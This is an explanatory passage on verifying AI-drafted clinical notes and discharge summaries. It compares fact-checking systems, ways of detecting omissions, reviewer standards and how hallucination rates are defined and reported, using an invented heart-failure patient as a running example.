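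"Start carvedilol today" would agree with the leaflet but could be poor advice. The patient has swollen ankles and is increasingly breathless, and doctors usually control fluid retention before starting a beta-blocker because the drug can make heart failure worse at first. The leaflet does not mention this. A model that adds the warning from parametric knowledge should label it "guideline" only if it can quote one. Otherwise the warning is still worth including, labelled as an inference so that the doctor knows to check it.

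## Checking a draft against the patient's record

Some hospitals and companies are developing software that checks a draft before a clinician signs it. The designers have to choose what to check the draft against, and the main options are general medical knowledge and this patient's record. The table shows both checks applied to three statements about the invented patient.

| Statement | Check against medical knowledge | Check against the record |
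|---|---|---|
| "The patient takes carvedilol." | Plausible, because it is a standard drug for this condition | Fails, because the medication list has only lisinopril and furosemide |
| "The medication list has no beta-blocker." | Doubtful, because doctors usually prescribe one | Passes |
| "Furosemide makes the body retain fluid." | False, because it removes fluid | Not addressed, because the record does not describe what the drug does |

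The check against medical knowledge accepts the false statement about carvedilol. It may also flag the true statement about beta-blockers, even though the doctor needs that information.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a test on simulated family-practice records, includes a similar case. An AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease, a common reason. A clinician who read the full record found that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

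Checking a draft against the record still requires some medical knowledge. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The record lists nitroprusside, and a checker needs general knowledge to recognize it as a vasodilator. Similarly, "takes a diuretic" is correct for the invented patient because furosemide is a diuretic.

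A claim should not count as supported just because it is plausible. Liu and colleagues gave this rule to the model that compared AI summaries with summaries by the patients' own clinicians. They also told the model to treat certainty as part of the claim, so "started carvedilol" would contradict a summary that says the doctor is only considering it.

### VeriFact

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a program from Stanford University that checks text about a patient against the notes in that patient's record. It works in four steps:

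1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the draft as short claims that each make one point. The program can also check whole sentences.
2. The program splits the notes in the record in the same way and stores the pieces as facts.
3. For each claim, it searches for facts with a similar meaning or the same words, and another model ranks the results. The best versions kept 50 facts per claim, along with the type and date of the note each came from.
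4. The language model then acts as an LLM judge, a model that decides whether another model's statements are supported. It labels each claim Supported, Not Supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or Not Addressed (not mentioned), and explains why.

In one example, according to an AI summary, doctors gave a 77-year-old man a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. That reason was plausible, but nurses had noted that the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact labeled the claim Not Supported.

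Suppose the draft for the invented patient reads "On lisinopril and carvedilol. No known allergies." The program would split it into three claims:

| Claim | What the search might find | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes lisinopril. | "Lisinopril 10 mg once a day" (medication list) | Supported |
| The patient takes carvedilol. | The medication list, and the leaflet's sentence on standard drugs | Not Supported if the list is complete, otherwise Not Addressed |
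| The patient has no known allergies. | Nothing about allergies | Not Addressed |

Chung and colleagues tested the program on two hospital summaries for each of 100 patients, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. Three clinicians labeled every claim and every sentence, and the majority decided the correct label. If all three disagreed, further clinicians decided. The table shows the results for the language model's summaries.

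| Unit checked | Agreement among clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The figure rose to 93.2% in the version of the study that the journal *NEJM AI* published in December 2025, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues released the final data in August 2026 as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), which contains 13,070 claims and sentences and the output of 54 versions of the program. The 93.2% is the best version's score, and picking the best of many versions on the same patients tends to inflate the score slightly.

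Chung and colleagues take the comparison with 88.5% to suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the two percentages measure different things. The clinicians' figure compares individuals with one another, while VeriFact's compares the program with a majority decision, which removes many individual mistakes. Suppose that there were only two labels and that each clinician independently matched the correct one 94% of the time. Two clinicians would then agree when both were right or both were wrong:

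0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89

Clinicians who agree with each other 89% of the time could each be about as accurate as VeriFact. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that VeriFact performs roughly as well as one clinician.

Agreement was also much lower, at 34.0%, on single claims that at least one clinician labeled Not Supported, which are the claims that matter most here. A two-to-one split among three people counts as 33%, because only one of the three pairs agrees, so the clinicians rarely all rejected a claim. The carvedilol example suggests one reason, since the right label depends on whether the reader thinks the medication list is complete.

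VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes. Even with the two negative labels merged, its agreement on single claims was 79.2%. A doctor who adds something the patient said at the bedside may therefore get a warning about a true statement. Running the check before the doctor edits the draft would avoid some of these warnings.

The splitting step can introduce its own errors. One AI summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model splitting the summary turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the eye infection, which such a test cannot do.

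### Fixed rules and a map of the record

An LLM judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it checks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with fixed rules. Its program turns each statement into four fields: a medical item such as a drug, what the statement says about it, a value and a time. For the invented patient, one set of fields would be lisinopril, dose, 10 mg, current.

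For each statement in the draft, the program finds the most similar statement in the record, using models that compare meaning but do not generate text. Rules then compare the two for negation, numbers, dates and logical consistency. If the draft gave lisinopril as 100 mg and the record gave a different dose, the number rule would flag it. The most similar statement can be a poor match. If the record has nothing closer, the program may pair "patient treated with antibiotics" with a statement about a scan, and the rules must then reject the pair.

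A programmer can trace each verdict to a rule, and the same input always gives the same result. But rules cover only the wording and situations their designers anticipated, and a mistake in filling the four fields carries through to the verdict. In this study, clinicians checked the extracted fields, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, describe a system that first turns the patient's record into a graph, a network that links diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. A language model retrieves the part of the graph that relates to each sentence of a discharge summary and gives the sentence one of four grades:

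| Grade | Meaning | Possible example for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record states it | Takes furosemide |
| E2 | The record supports it indirectly | Has high blood pressure |
| E3 | Nothing in the record supports it | Allergic to penicillin |
| E4 | The record contradicts it | Ejection fraction is 60% |

The second grade could let information confusion through. In Ye and colleagues' example, long-term metformin use weakly supports "the patient has diabetes", even without a recorded diagnosis. By the same reasoning, lisinopril would support "the patient has high blood pressure", because many people take it for that condition. But the invented patient may take it only for heart failure. A reader should see such a sentence marked as an inference, but the system counts only E3 and E4 as hallucinations.

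The table compares the results of the three systems.

| System | How it decides | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFact | LLM judge with retrieved facts | AI summaries for 100 patients | 93.2% agreement with clinicians |
| Zeba and colleagues | Fixed rules | 3,786 statements from 104 summaries | Precision 89%, recall 82%, F1 0.86 |
| CuraView | Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with a graph | 1,103 sentences about 50 patients | For contradictions, precision 76.5%, recall 90.9%, F1 0.83 |

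These figures do not show which system is better, since agreement can be high simply because most of a draft is correct. If 90% of a draft's claims were supported, a program that labeled every claim Supported would have 90% agreement without finding any errors.

CuraView's figures come from tests on errors that another part of the system had planted, such as changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg or pneumonia to tuberculosis. The same program produced the errors for training and testing, so the detector was tested on the kind of error it had been trained to find. Errors that a model makes on its own may be harder to detect. They are probably also rarer, which would make a larger share of the warnings false.

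### When the record is wrong or the evidence is general

VeriFact treats everything in a patient's notes as true, so a draft that repeats an error from a signed note will pass. Correcting the error in a new note may not help, since the old note stays in the record and the search can still retrieve it. Showing the judge the date of each note could help, but Chung and colleagues found little difference between ordering the facts by time and ordering them by relevance.

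Gaps in the record cause the opposite problem. When a patient is new to a hospital and nobody has imported the old notes, VeriFact will label many true statements as Not Addressed.

A leaflet can also be mistaken for evidence about the patient. VeriFact stores pieces of the notes as facts about this patient, and a search for "takes carvedilol" would probably rank the leaflet's sentence on carvedilol highly. A careful judge would notice that the sentence describes standard treatment, but one that only looks for the drug's name would not. Chung and colleagues did not test this case separately. It would help to remove template text before the search, and to accept only medication lists, prescriptions and statements about the patient as support for a claim that the patient takes a drug.

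### Facts missing from the draft

A checker that goes through a draft claim by claim cannot find what the draft leaves out. If the draft for the invented patient never mentions apixaban, there is no claim to check. This gap is serious because omissions can be more common than inventions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of Epic's chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries.

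In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges do badly at spotting omissions when they read a draft alongside its source text. They built 500 pairs of consultation notes, identical except that one note in each pair had a fact removed, added or changed. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would give 0.5.

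Across eight simple judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or changed fact and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The task is harder in normal use because the judge has no perfect copy for comparison. The two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. A judge from the researchers' own commercial system showed the same weakness.

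These judges used a GPT model with its reasoning turned off. A Gemini model whose reasoning could not be turned off did better with one design. It found about 20% of the omissions, with false alarms on less than 4% of complete notes, but was still much better at detecting added and changed facts than omissions.

The most helpful method was to list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. This gives the model a specific question to answer, such as "Does the note mention apixaban?", rather than a general one like "Is anything missing?"

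| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple design that scored notes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt with the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best of these methods missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission. All of them did poorly when a fact was missing from one part of the note but appeared in another. For instance, a note might mention an examination finding only in the assessment.

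A list of every fact in a long hospital record would be too long to be useful, so a checker also has to judge which facts matter. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians named the key facts of each case, and a panel of language models checked whether the summary included them. The panel's agreement with the majority of seven physicians, corrected for chance, was 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. This method suits product testing better than daily use, because a clinician has to list the key facts for every patient.

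OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, learns what matters from doctors' past summaries. For 5,000 hospital admissions, the researchers used GPT-5-mini to mark the sentences in the notes whose content also appeared in the doctor's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences would be marked for new patients. The system ranks the sentences in a new record, keeps the top 100 and asks a language model whether the AI summary covers each one. It then shows the clinician the ones the summary leaves out.

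Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which system had made the suggestions. One of the systems used GPT-5-mini to judge the importance of every sentence.

| Omissions per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

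The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Each suggestion is a sentence from the patient's own notes, so the system cannot invent a missing fact, although it can suggest one that is outdated or unimportant. Both clinicians rejected 109 of its 250 suggestions.

The study does not show how many omissions the system missed, because nobody searched the full records for them. In a larger set of patients, only about half of the sentences that matched the doctors' summaries ranked in the top 100, although some of the rest may have repeated facts that were already there. The model also learns doctors' habits, so if doctors often left a certain kind of fact out of their summaries, it would rank such facts low.

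### A real quotation can still be poor evidence

A system can also require the writing model to attach a quotation to each statement. As with the extraction form, searching the record for the exact words shows whether the quotation is real, but not whether it supports the statement:

| Statement | Quotation from the record | What the quotation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril 10 mg once a day. | "Lisinopril 10 mg once a day" | All of it |
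| Takes lisinopril 10 mg for high blood pressure. | "Lisinopril 10 mg once a day" | The drug and dose, but not the reason |
| Takes carvedilol. | "Standard drugs for heart failure … include carvedilol" | None of it, because the sentence is about patients in general |

In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, the usual problem was partial support, as in the second row. For 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims, an exact quotation supported at least part of the claim, but usually not all of it. Smaller models often failed at the earlier step of quoting the guideline accurately. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guideline's wording, even after allowing for small formatting differences.

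The study used guidelines, so its rates may not apply to patient records, where the sentences are shorter and a quotation can come from the wrong date or describe a relative. But the same procedure can be applied to records. A program first checks that every claim has a quotation and that the quoted words appear in the record. An LLM judge then reads only the claim and the quotation and decides whether the quotation supports every detail.

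A quotation saves time only if the doctor reads it, but quotations can also make readers less careful. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of a citation as proof.

### What to check before signing

A clinician does not have time to check everything in a draft. In the VeriFact study, clinicians spent 1,618 hours giving three labels to each of 13,290 claims and sentences, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that rate, checking a summary with 30 claims would take one clinician more than an hour.

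The errors that Fox and colleagues found in their audit of three scribes suggest where to look first:

| Part of the draft | What to check | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Name, sex and dates | The patient's details in the record | An invented name, or "yesterday" turned into the wrong date |
| Allergies | What the patient said, and the allergy list | "No known allergies" when nobody asked |
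| Medications | Each drug's name, dose and status | A recommended drug listed as a current one |
| Examination | What the clinician examined | Findings after a telephone call |
| Tests and treatment | Orders and results | A planned test recorded as done |

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests and procedures, which fits this list. Omissions need a different approach. Before opening the draft, the clinician could write down the few most important facts, then look for each one in it. This method helped LLM judges, but Fox and colleagues did not test it on people.

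There is little direct evidence on how many errors clinicians catch, and the results vary widely:

- *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to spot than the fluent inventions of a language model.
- In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in.
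- Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of them, with similar rates for omissions and other errors.

The experiment with planted errors is the best guide to what reviewers miss, because the researchers knew where the errors were. But it used messages to patients, which differ from clinical notes, and the emergency department result concerns a single invention.

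Doctors also differ in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. The doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey doesn't measure how many remained in the notes they signed.

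## Deciding what counts as an error and counting it

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies with hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of this range reflects real differences between models and tasks. But researchers also use different units and definitions of an error, and either choice can change the rate severalfold for the same notes.

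### Sentences, notes and errors

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes they studied. If errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one, so a company could describe the same product as having an error rate of 1.5% or 36%.

The 36% is probably too high, because errors tend to occur together. A scribe that invents a patient's name may repeat it throughout the note, and a poor recording can cause several mistakes at once. In the data behind the 1.47%, one of the 18 setups produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations (28%) in under 6% of the notes. The audit of three commercial scribes shows the same pattern. Fox and colleagues estimate that their findings represent about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. If those errors had fallen on notes at random, about 37% of the notes would have had at least one (1 − (1 − 1/565)²⁶⁵),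 but the actual share was 31.3%. More than half of the notes had no findings, while one had 18.

A made-up example shows how much clustering matters. Suppose that ten notes of 30 sentences each contain six false sentences in total:

| Measure | All six in one note | One in each of six notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 2% | 2% |
| Errors per note | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Notes with at least one error | 10% | 60% |

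Other studies use different units. The review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* includes an early test in which ChatGPT-4 made an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. That 86% is a share of errors, so it does not show how many notes had an omission. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians judged 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues report that 18% of those notes had an accidental omission, close to the 15.4% in their own audit. However, omissions made up only 23.1% of all errors in the audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier studies.

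Even guidance on measurement can mix up units. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends reporting the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error. It then suggests comparing the result with 26.3%, which is the average share of key elements in a case that scribes got wrong in a test of five scribes. A scribe that got only 10% of the elements wrong could still have an error in most of its notes.

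### Whether an inference counts as an error

Researchers at Augnito, a company that makes clinical documentation software, argue that many published hallucination rates are too high because the judges are too literal. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), they had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 transcripts and compared two versions of an LLM judge. The first counted anything nobody had directly stated as a hallucination, while the second accepted any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% with the first judge, 9.1% with the second and 10.4% with human annotators.

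The paper sorts the statements in a note into five tiers:

| Tier | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | The patient mentions a headache, and the note lists a headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase, or another name for the same drug | Pain "after I eat" becomes "postprandial pain", or Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain and use of antacids become "likely peptic ulcer disease" | Supported |
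| 4. Speculation | A family history of bowel cancer that nobody mentioned | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | An alcohol-related problem in a patient who denies drinking | Hallucinated |

Another rule limits what the judge can accept as inference. If a note states a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration that has no equivalent in the conversation, or a test or procedure that nobody mentioned, the judge must mark it as a hallucination.

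There is a strong case against judging the second tier literally. "Without emesis" in a note means the same as a patient's "no vomiting", and marking it as an invention gives a hospital no information about safety. There is also a good argument against judging the third tier literally. In the paper's sample consultation, a man has burning pain after meals and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never says "ulcer disease". A note without a working diagnosis would be less useful to the next doctor, and developers who penalize every inference may end up with models that leave such diagnoses out.

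The figures support the argument less strongly than they appear to. Two reviewers can both flag about 10% of statements and still flag different ones, and the paper does not report how many annotators there were or how often they and the judge agreed on individual statements. Besides new instructions, the second judge had access to a database of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names, so the instructions may explain only part of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1%.

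The paper also does not divide that fall among the tiers. It lists ten claims from one note that the literal judge rejected and the other judge accepted. Five are paraphrases or alternative drug names, and five are inferences. If the full set of notes has a similar mix, much of the fall comes from accepting paraphrases and alternative drug names, which hardly anyone would dispute.

### When a guideline stands in for a decision

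One of the five inferences is a recommendation to consider referring the patient to a stomach specialist if the symptoms persist. The doctor did not mention a referral, but the judge accepted the inference because guidelines recommend a referral when the first treatment fails. The paper also defends notes that include an order for an HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, for patients with typical diabetes symptoms, even though nobody stated the order. This conflicts with the paper's rule against tests that nobody mentioned.

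The plan section should record what the doctor decided for this patient. A judge that accepts a plan item because it matches a guideline is treating general medical knowledge as evidence of a decision, which is information confusion. It will also be most lenient toward the most standard treatments, which a model is most likely to add and a busy doctor is least likely to question. If a note lists an HbA1c test that nobody ordered, staff may wait for a result that never comes. And if the doctor had a reason to depart from the guideline, the note will not show it.

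The judge also accepted the examination finding "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the sample transcript contains no vital signs. The sample note also records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, though the man said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the model seems to have assumed he smoked a pack a day.

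The paper claims that its more lenient judge still catches real fabrications. Its two examples are a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, a group of antibiotics. Neither appears in the printed note, so they seem to be illustrations added for the comparison. Both are much easier to reject than a sensible order that nobody spoke aloud.

### Three statements under both standards

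Suppose a scribe drafts a note from an earlier visit by the invented patient. The patient describes breathlessness on the stairs, and the doctor mentions swollen ankles and reads out an ejection fraction of 30%. The doctor does not name a diagnosis or discuss any new drug. The draft contains three statements that nobody made:

| Statement in the draft | Literal standard | Standard that accepts inference |
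|---|---|---|
| "Beta-blocker started." | Error | Should be an error, but the rule has a gap |
| "Consider a beta-blocker." | Error | Probably accepted, like the specialist referral |
| "Likely heart failure." | Error | Accepted |

"Beta-blocker started" reports an event that medical knowledge cannot confirm, so it should count as an error under any standard. Augnito's rule would clearly reject "carvedilol started" because carvedilol is a specific drug, but a judge that reads the rule narrowly might accept "beta-blocker started" as consistent with guidelines because beta-blockers are a class of drugs. The rule would be safer if it covered any treatment that the note presents as given, prescribed or ordered.

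Unlike the invented prescription, "likely heart failure" interprets facts that came up in the visit. A literal standard counts both as the same kind of error, which makes the error rate a poor guide to danger. Still, the doctor may have deliberately not made a diagnosis yet, perhaps to wait for another test. The draft should mark the diagnosis as an inference for the doctor to confirm, and a study should count it separately from errors and stated facts.

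The hardest of the three to classify is "consider a beta-blocker". It is good advice, and it does not claim that the patient takes one. But in a signed note, a reader will take it as the doctor's own thinking, and the next doctor may assume that someone has already weighed the drug against this patient's history. It is unsupported as a record of the visit, but would be acceptable in a separate box of suggestions from the software.

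The literal standard therefore counts both the dangerous statement and a reasonable one as errors, while the accepting standard allows a plan that nobody made. A better standard would depend on the type of statement. Medical knowledge can support an interpretation of stated facts, but it cannot establish that someone took a drug, ordered a test, examined the patient or made a decision.

### Changing only the reviewer's instructions

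Fox and colleagues measured how much the standard for accepting an error matters by repeating part of their own audit. They took 115 of the 565 notes and the 1,295 possible errors that the search stage had found in them and rated important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 had already reviewed these under an instruction to reject any proposed error if it could defend doing so or was in doubt. The researchers then gave the same model the same notes and transcripts, but told it to accept a proposed error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

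| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, accept if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of notes with an error from 28% to 97%. Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict on 902 proposed errors, always from rejected to accepted. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the original instruction roughly doubled the share of notes with an error, but adding a second and third model to the review made almost no difference.

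Fox and colleagues call the original instruction strict. It requires strict evidence of an error and has reviewers excuse "justified clinical inference". Augnito's literal judge is strict about the note and excuses nothing. A "strict" review can therefore produce a very low error rate or a very high one, so the word means little unless the study prints the instruction.

Neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate. Some evidence suggests that the audit's main standard misses real errors. Two clinicians reviewed a total of 13 proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. However, these clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the software flagged.

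Clinicians may report far fewer errors when they have to find them without help. Fox and colleagues cite a study by another scribe company in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. In related work, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Human review is therefore not a fixed standard for measuring the software.

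The instruction also affects which kinds of errors are counted. Under the audit's main standard, the models accepted 32.2% of the proposed errors about doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check by comparing two numbers. They accepted only 6.1% of proposed omissions, partly because a fact stated anywhere in the note counted as present, even if it was missing from the section where a doctor would look for it. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, this explained ten.

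The lowest share, 4.5%, was for plans or possibilities that the note presented as done or definite. This category is the closest to reporting a recommended drug as one the patient takes. Deciding how firmly a doctor committed to a plan takes judgment, and the models had to reject a proposed error if they could defend what the note said. An audit could therefore report a modest overall rate while leaving out most of the cases of information confusion that its search had proposed, although some of those proposals were probably wrong.

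### Errors in notes that people write

An error rate for AI notes is more informative alongside the rate for notes that people write. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study of the scribe made by the company Suki, reports hallucination rates of 31% for AI notes and 20% for physicians' notes. For each of 97 recorded outpatient visits, the scribe wrote one note and a physician wrote another. Two reviewers from the same specialty, who didn't know who had written each note, then answered yes or no to whether any inaccuracies came from hallucinated content.

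The physicians had not been at the visits and worked from the same recordings and transcripts as the scribe. This makes the comparison fairer, because they could not add true details remembered from the examination room. It also makes their notes different from ordinary ones, which doctors write about patients they have just seen. Only one physician per specialty wrote the notes, so the 20% reflects the habits of five people. Despite the AI notes' higher hallucination rate, reviewers preferred them more often (47% of the time, compared with 39% for the physicians' notes).

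Suki has since questioned this kind of review. Its *The broken ruler* (2026) describes a test that used the same rating scale, the PDQI-9, on 84 pairs of notes. Two reviewers of the same note "didn't agree at all" on made-up or incorrect facts. The summary of the company's white paper, *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, adds that a data-formatting bug at first hid the worst disagreement.

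Palm and colleagues reported high agreement on hallucination, at 0.94 out of 1. The two results may not conflict. Their measure compares the spread of the reviewers' answers with the spread expected from random answers, so it can be high just because most answers are "no". Two reviewers who each flagged a random fifth of the notes would still agree on 68% of them (0.2² + 0.8²). The newer test also used different notes, so it does not prove that the reviewers in the older one disagreed. Suki also has an interest in the result because it is exploring its own rating method, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*.

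Studies of notes written by clinicians also find many unsupported statements. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared 49 recorded visits at clinics for US veterans with the notes that clinicians wrote afterward without a scribe. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The researchers suspect that some of these came from templates, which can insert normal examination findings that nobody checked. Some of the statements may be true, because a clinician can observe something without mentioning it aloud.

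An earlier study that Weiner and colleagues cite had a better way to identify false statements, because the researchers had written the cases and knew what the physicians should have heard. Trained actors played patients and secretly recorded 105 visits with 36 physicians. The physicians' notes contained 181 false findings, about 1.7 per visit, and left out 455 findings.

These studies show that people also invent details in their notes, but the rates they report cannot be compared with the 31.3% in the three-scribe audit. A fair comparison needs notes by people and by AI scribes for the same visits, and reviewers who apply the same instruction without knowing who wrote which. Quality scores cannot replace error counts, because a well-organized note can contain a wrong dose. In the blinded comparison of eleven AI scribes with eighteen people, the people's notes on back pain scored 43.8 out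 of 50 for quality and the scribes' notes scored 20.3, according to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes*.

### What a report of an error rate should state

NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. According to Fox and colleagues, there is no standard for producing that rate, so two suppliers' figures may not be comparable. The checklist by Khoruzhaya and colleagues would help. Under it, studies that use an LLM judge should publish the model, its version and its prompts, and measure the judge's agreement with people. Studies should also use at least two independent experts and report the clinical impact of hallucinations as well as their frequency.

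The table shows what a useful report might contain. All the numbers are made up.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Notes and source text | 200 notes from recorded visits, with no access to the patients' records |
| Rate in more than one unit | 44 notes (22%) with at least one false or unsupported statement, and 70 such statements in 6,000 sentences (1.2%) |
| Standard | Paraphrases accepted, inferences counted separately, and any unstated drug, test, order or examination counted as an error |
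| Reviewers | Two clinicians per note, with the full instructions and their agreement beyond chance |
| Severity | 15 of the 70 statements could change treatment |
| Omissions | 50 notes (25%) with at least one important omission |
| Comparison | The same review of clinicians' notes on the same visits |
| General knowledge presented as patient fact | 9 of the 70 statements |

The report should also show how uncertain the error rate is. In the audit's sample of 115 notes, 27.8% contained an error, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%. Fox and colleagues warn that a sample of this size cannot distinguish two products whose true error rates differ by ten percentage points.

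The last row of the table needs its own count because misheard words and invented content have different remedies. Reviewers could check whether a guideline, textbook or standard form would lead a reader to expect each unsupported statement about the patient. They could then record what the model did, such as listing a recommended drug as current, a planned test as done, or an undocumented allergy status as "no known allergies". This would classify the errors by content but would not show what caused them.

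The number of chances the model had to make an error also matters. Suppose that 5 of the 9 statements in the example report a drug as started when the doctor had only discussed it. Over 200 notes, that is 2.5%. But if doctors discussed a drug without starting it in only 60 of the visits, the model made the mistake in 5 of 60, or about 8%. A clinic where doctors often discuss treatments before starting them needs the second figure. A company could lower the first just by testing its scribe on more visits where no new drug comes up.
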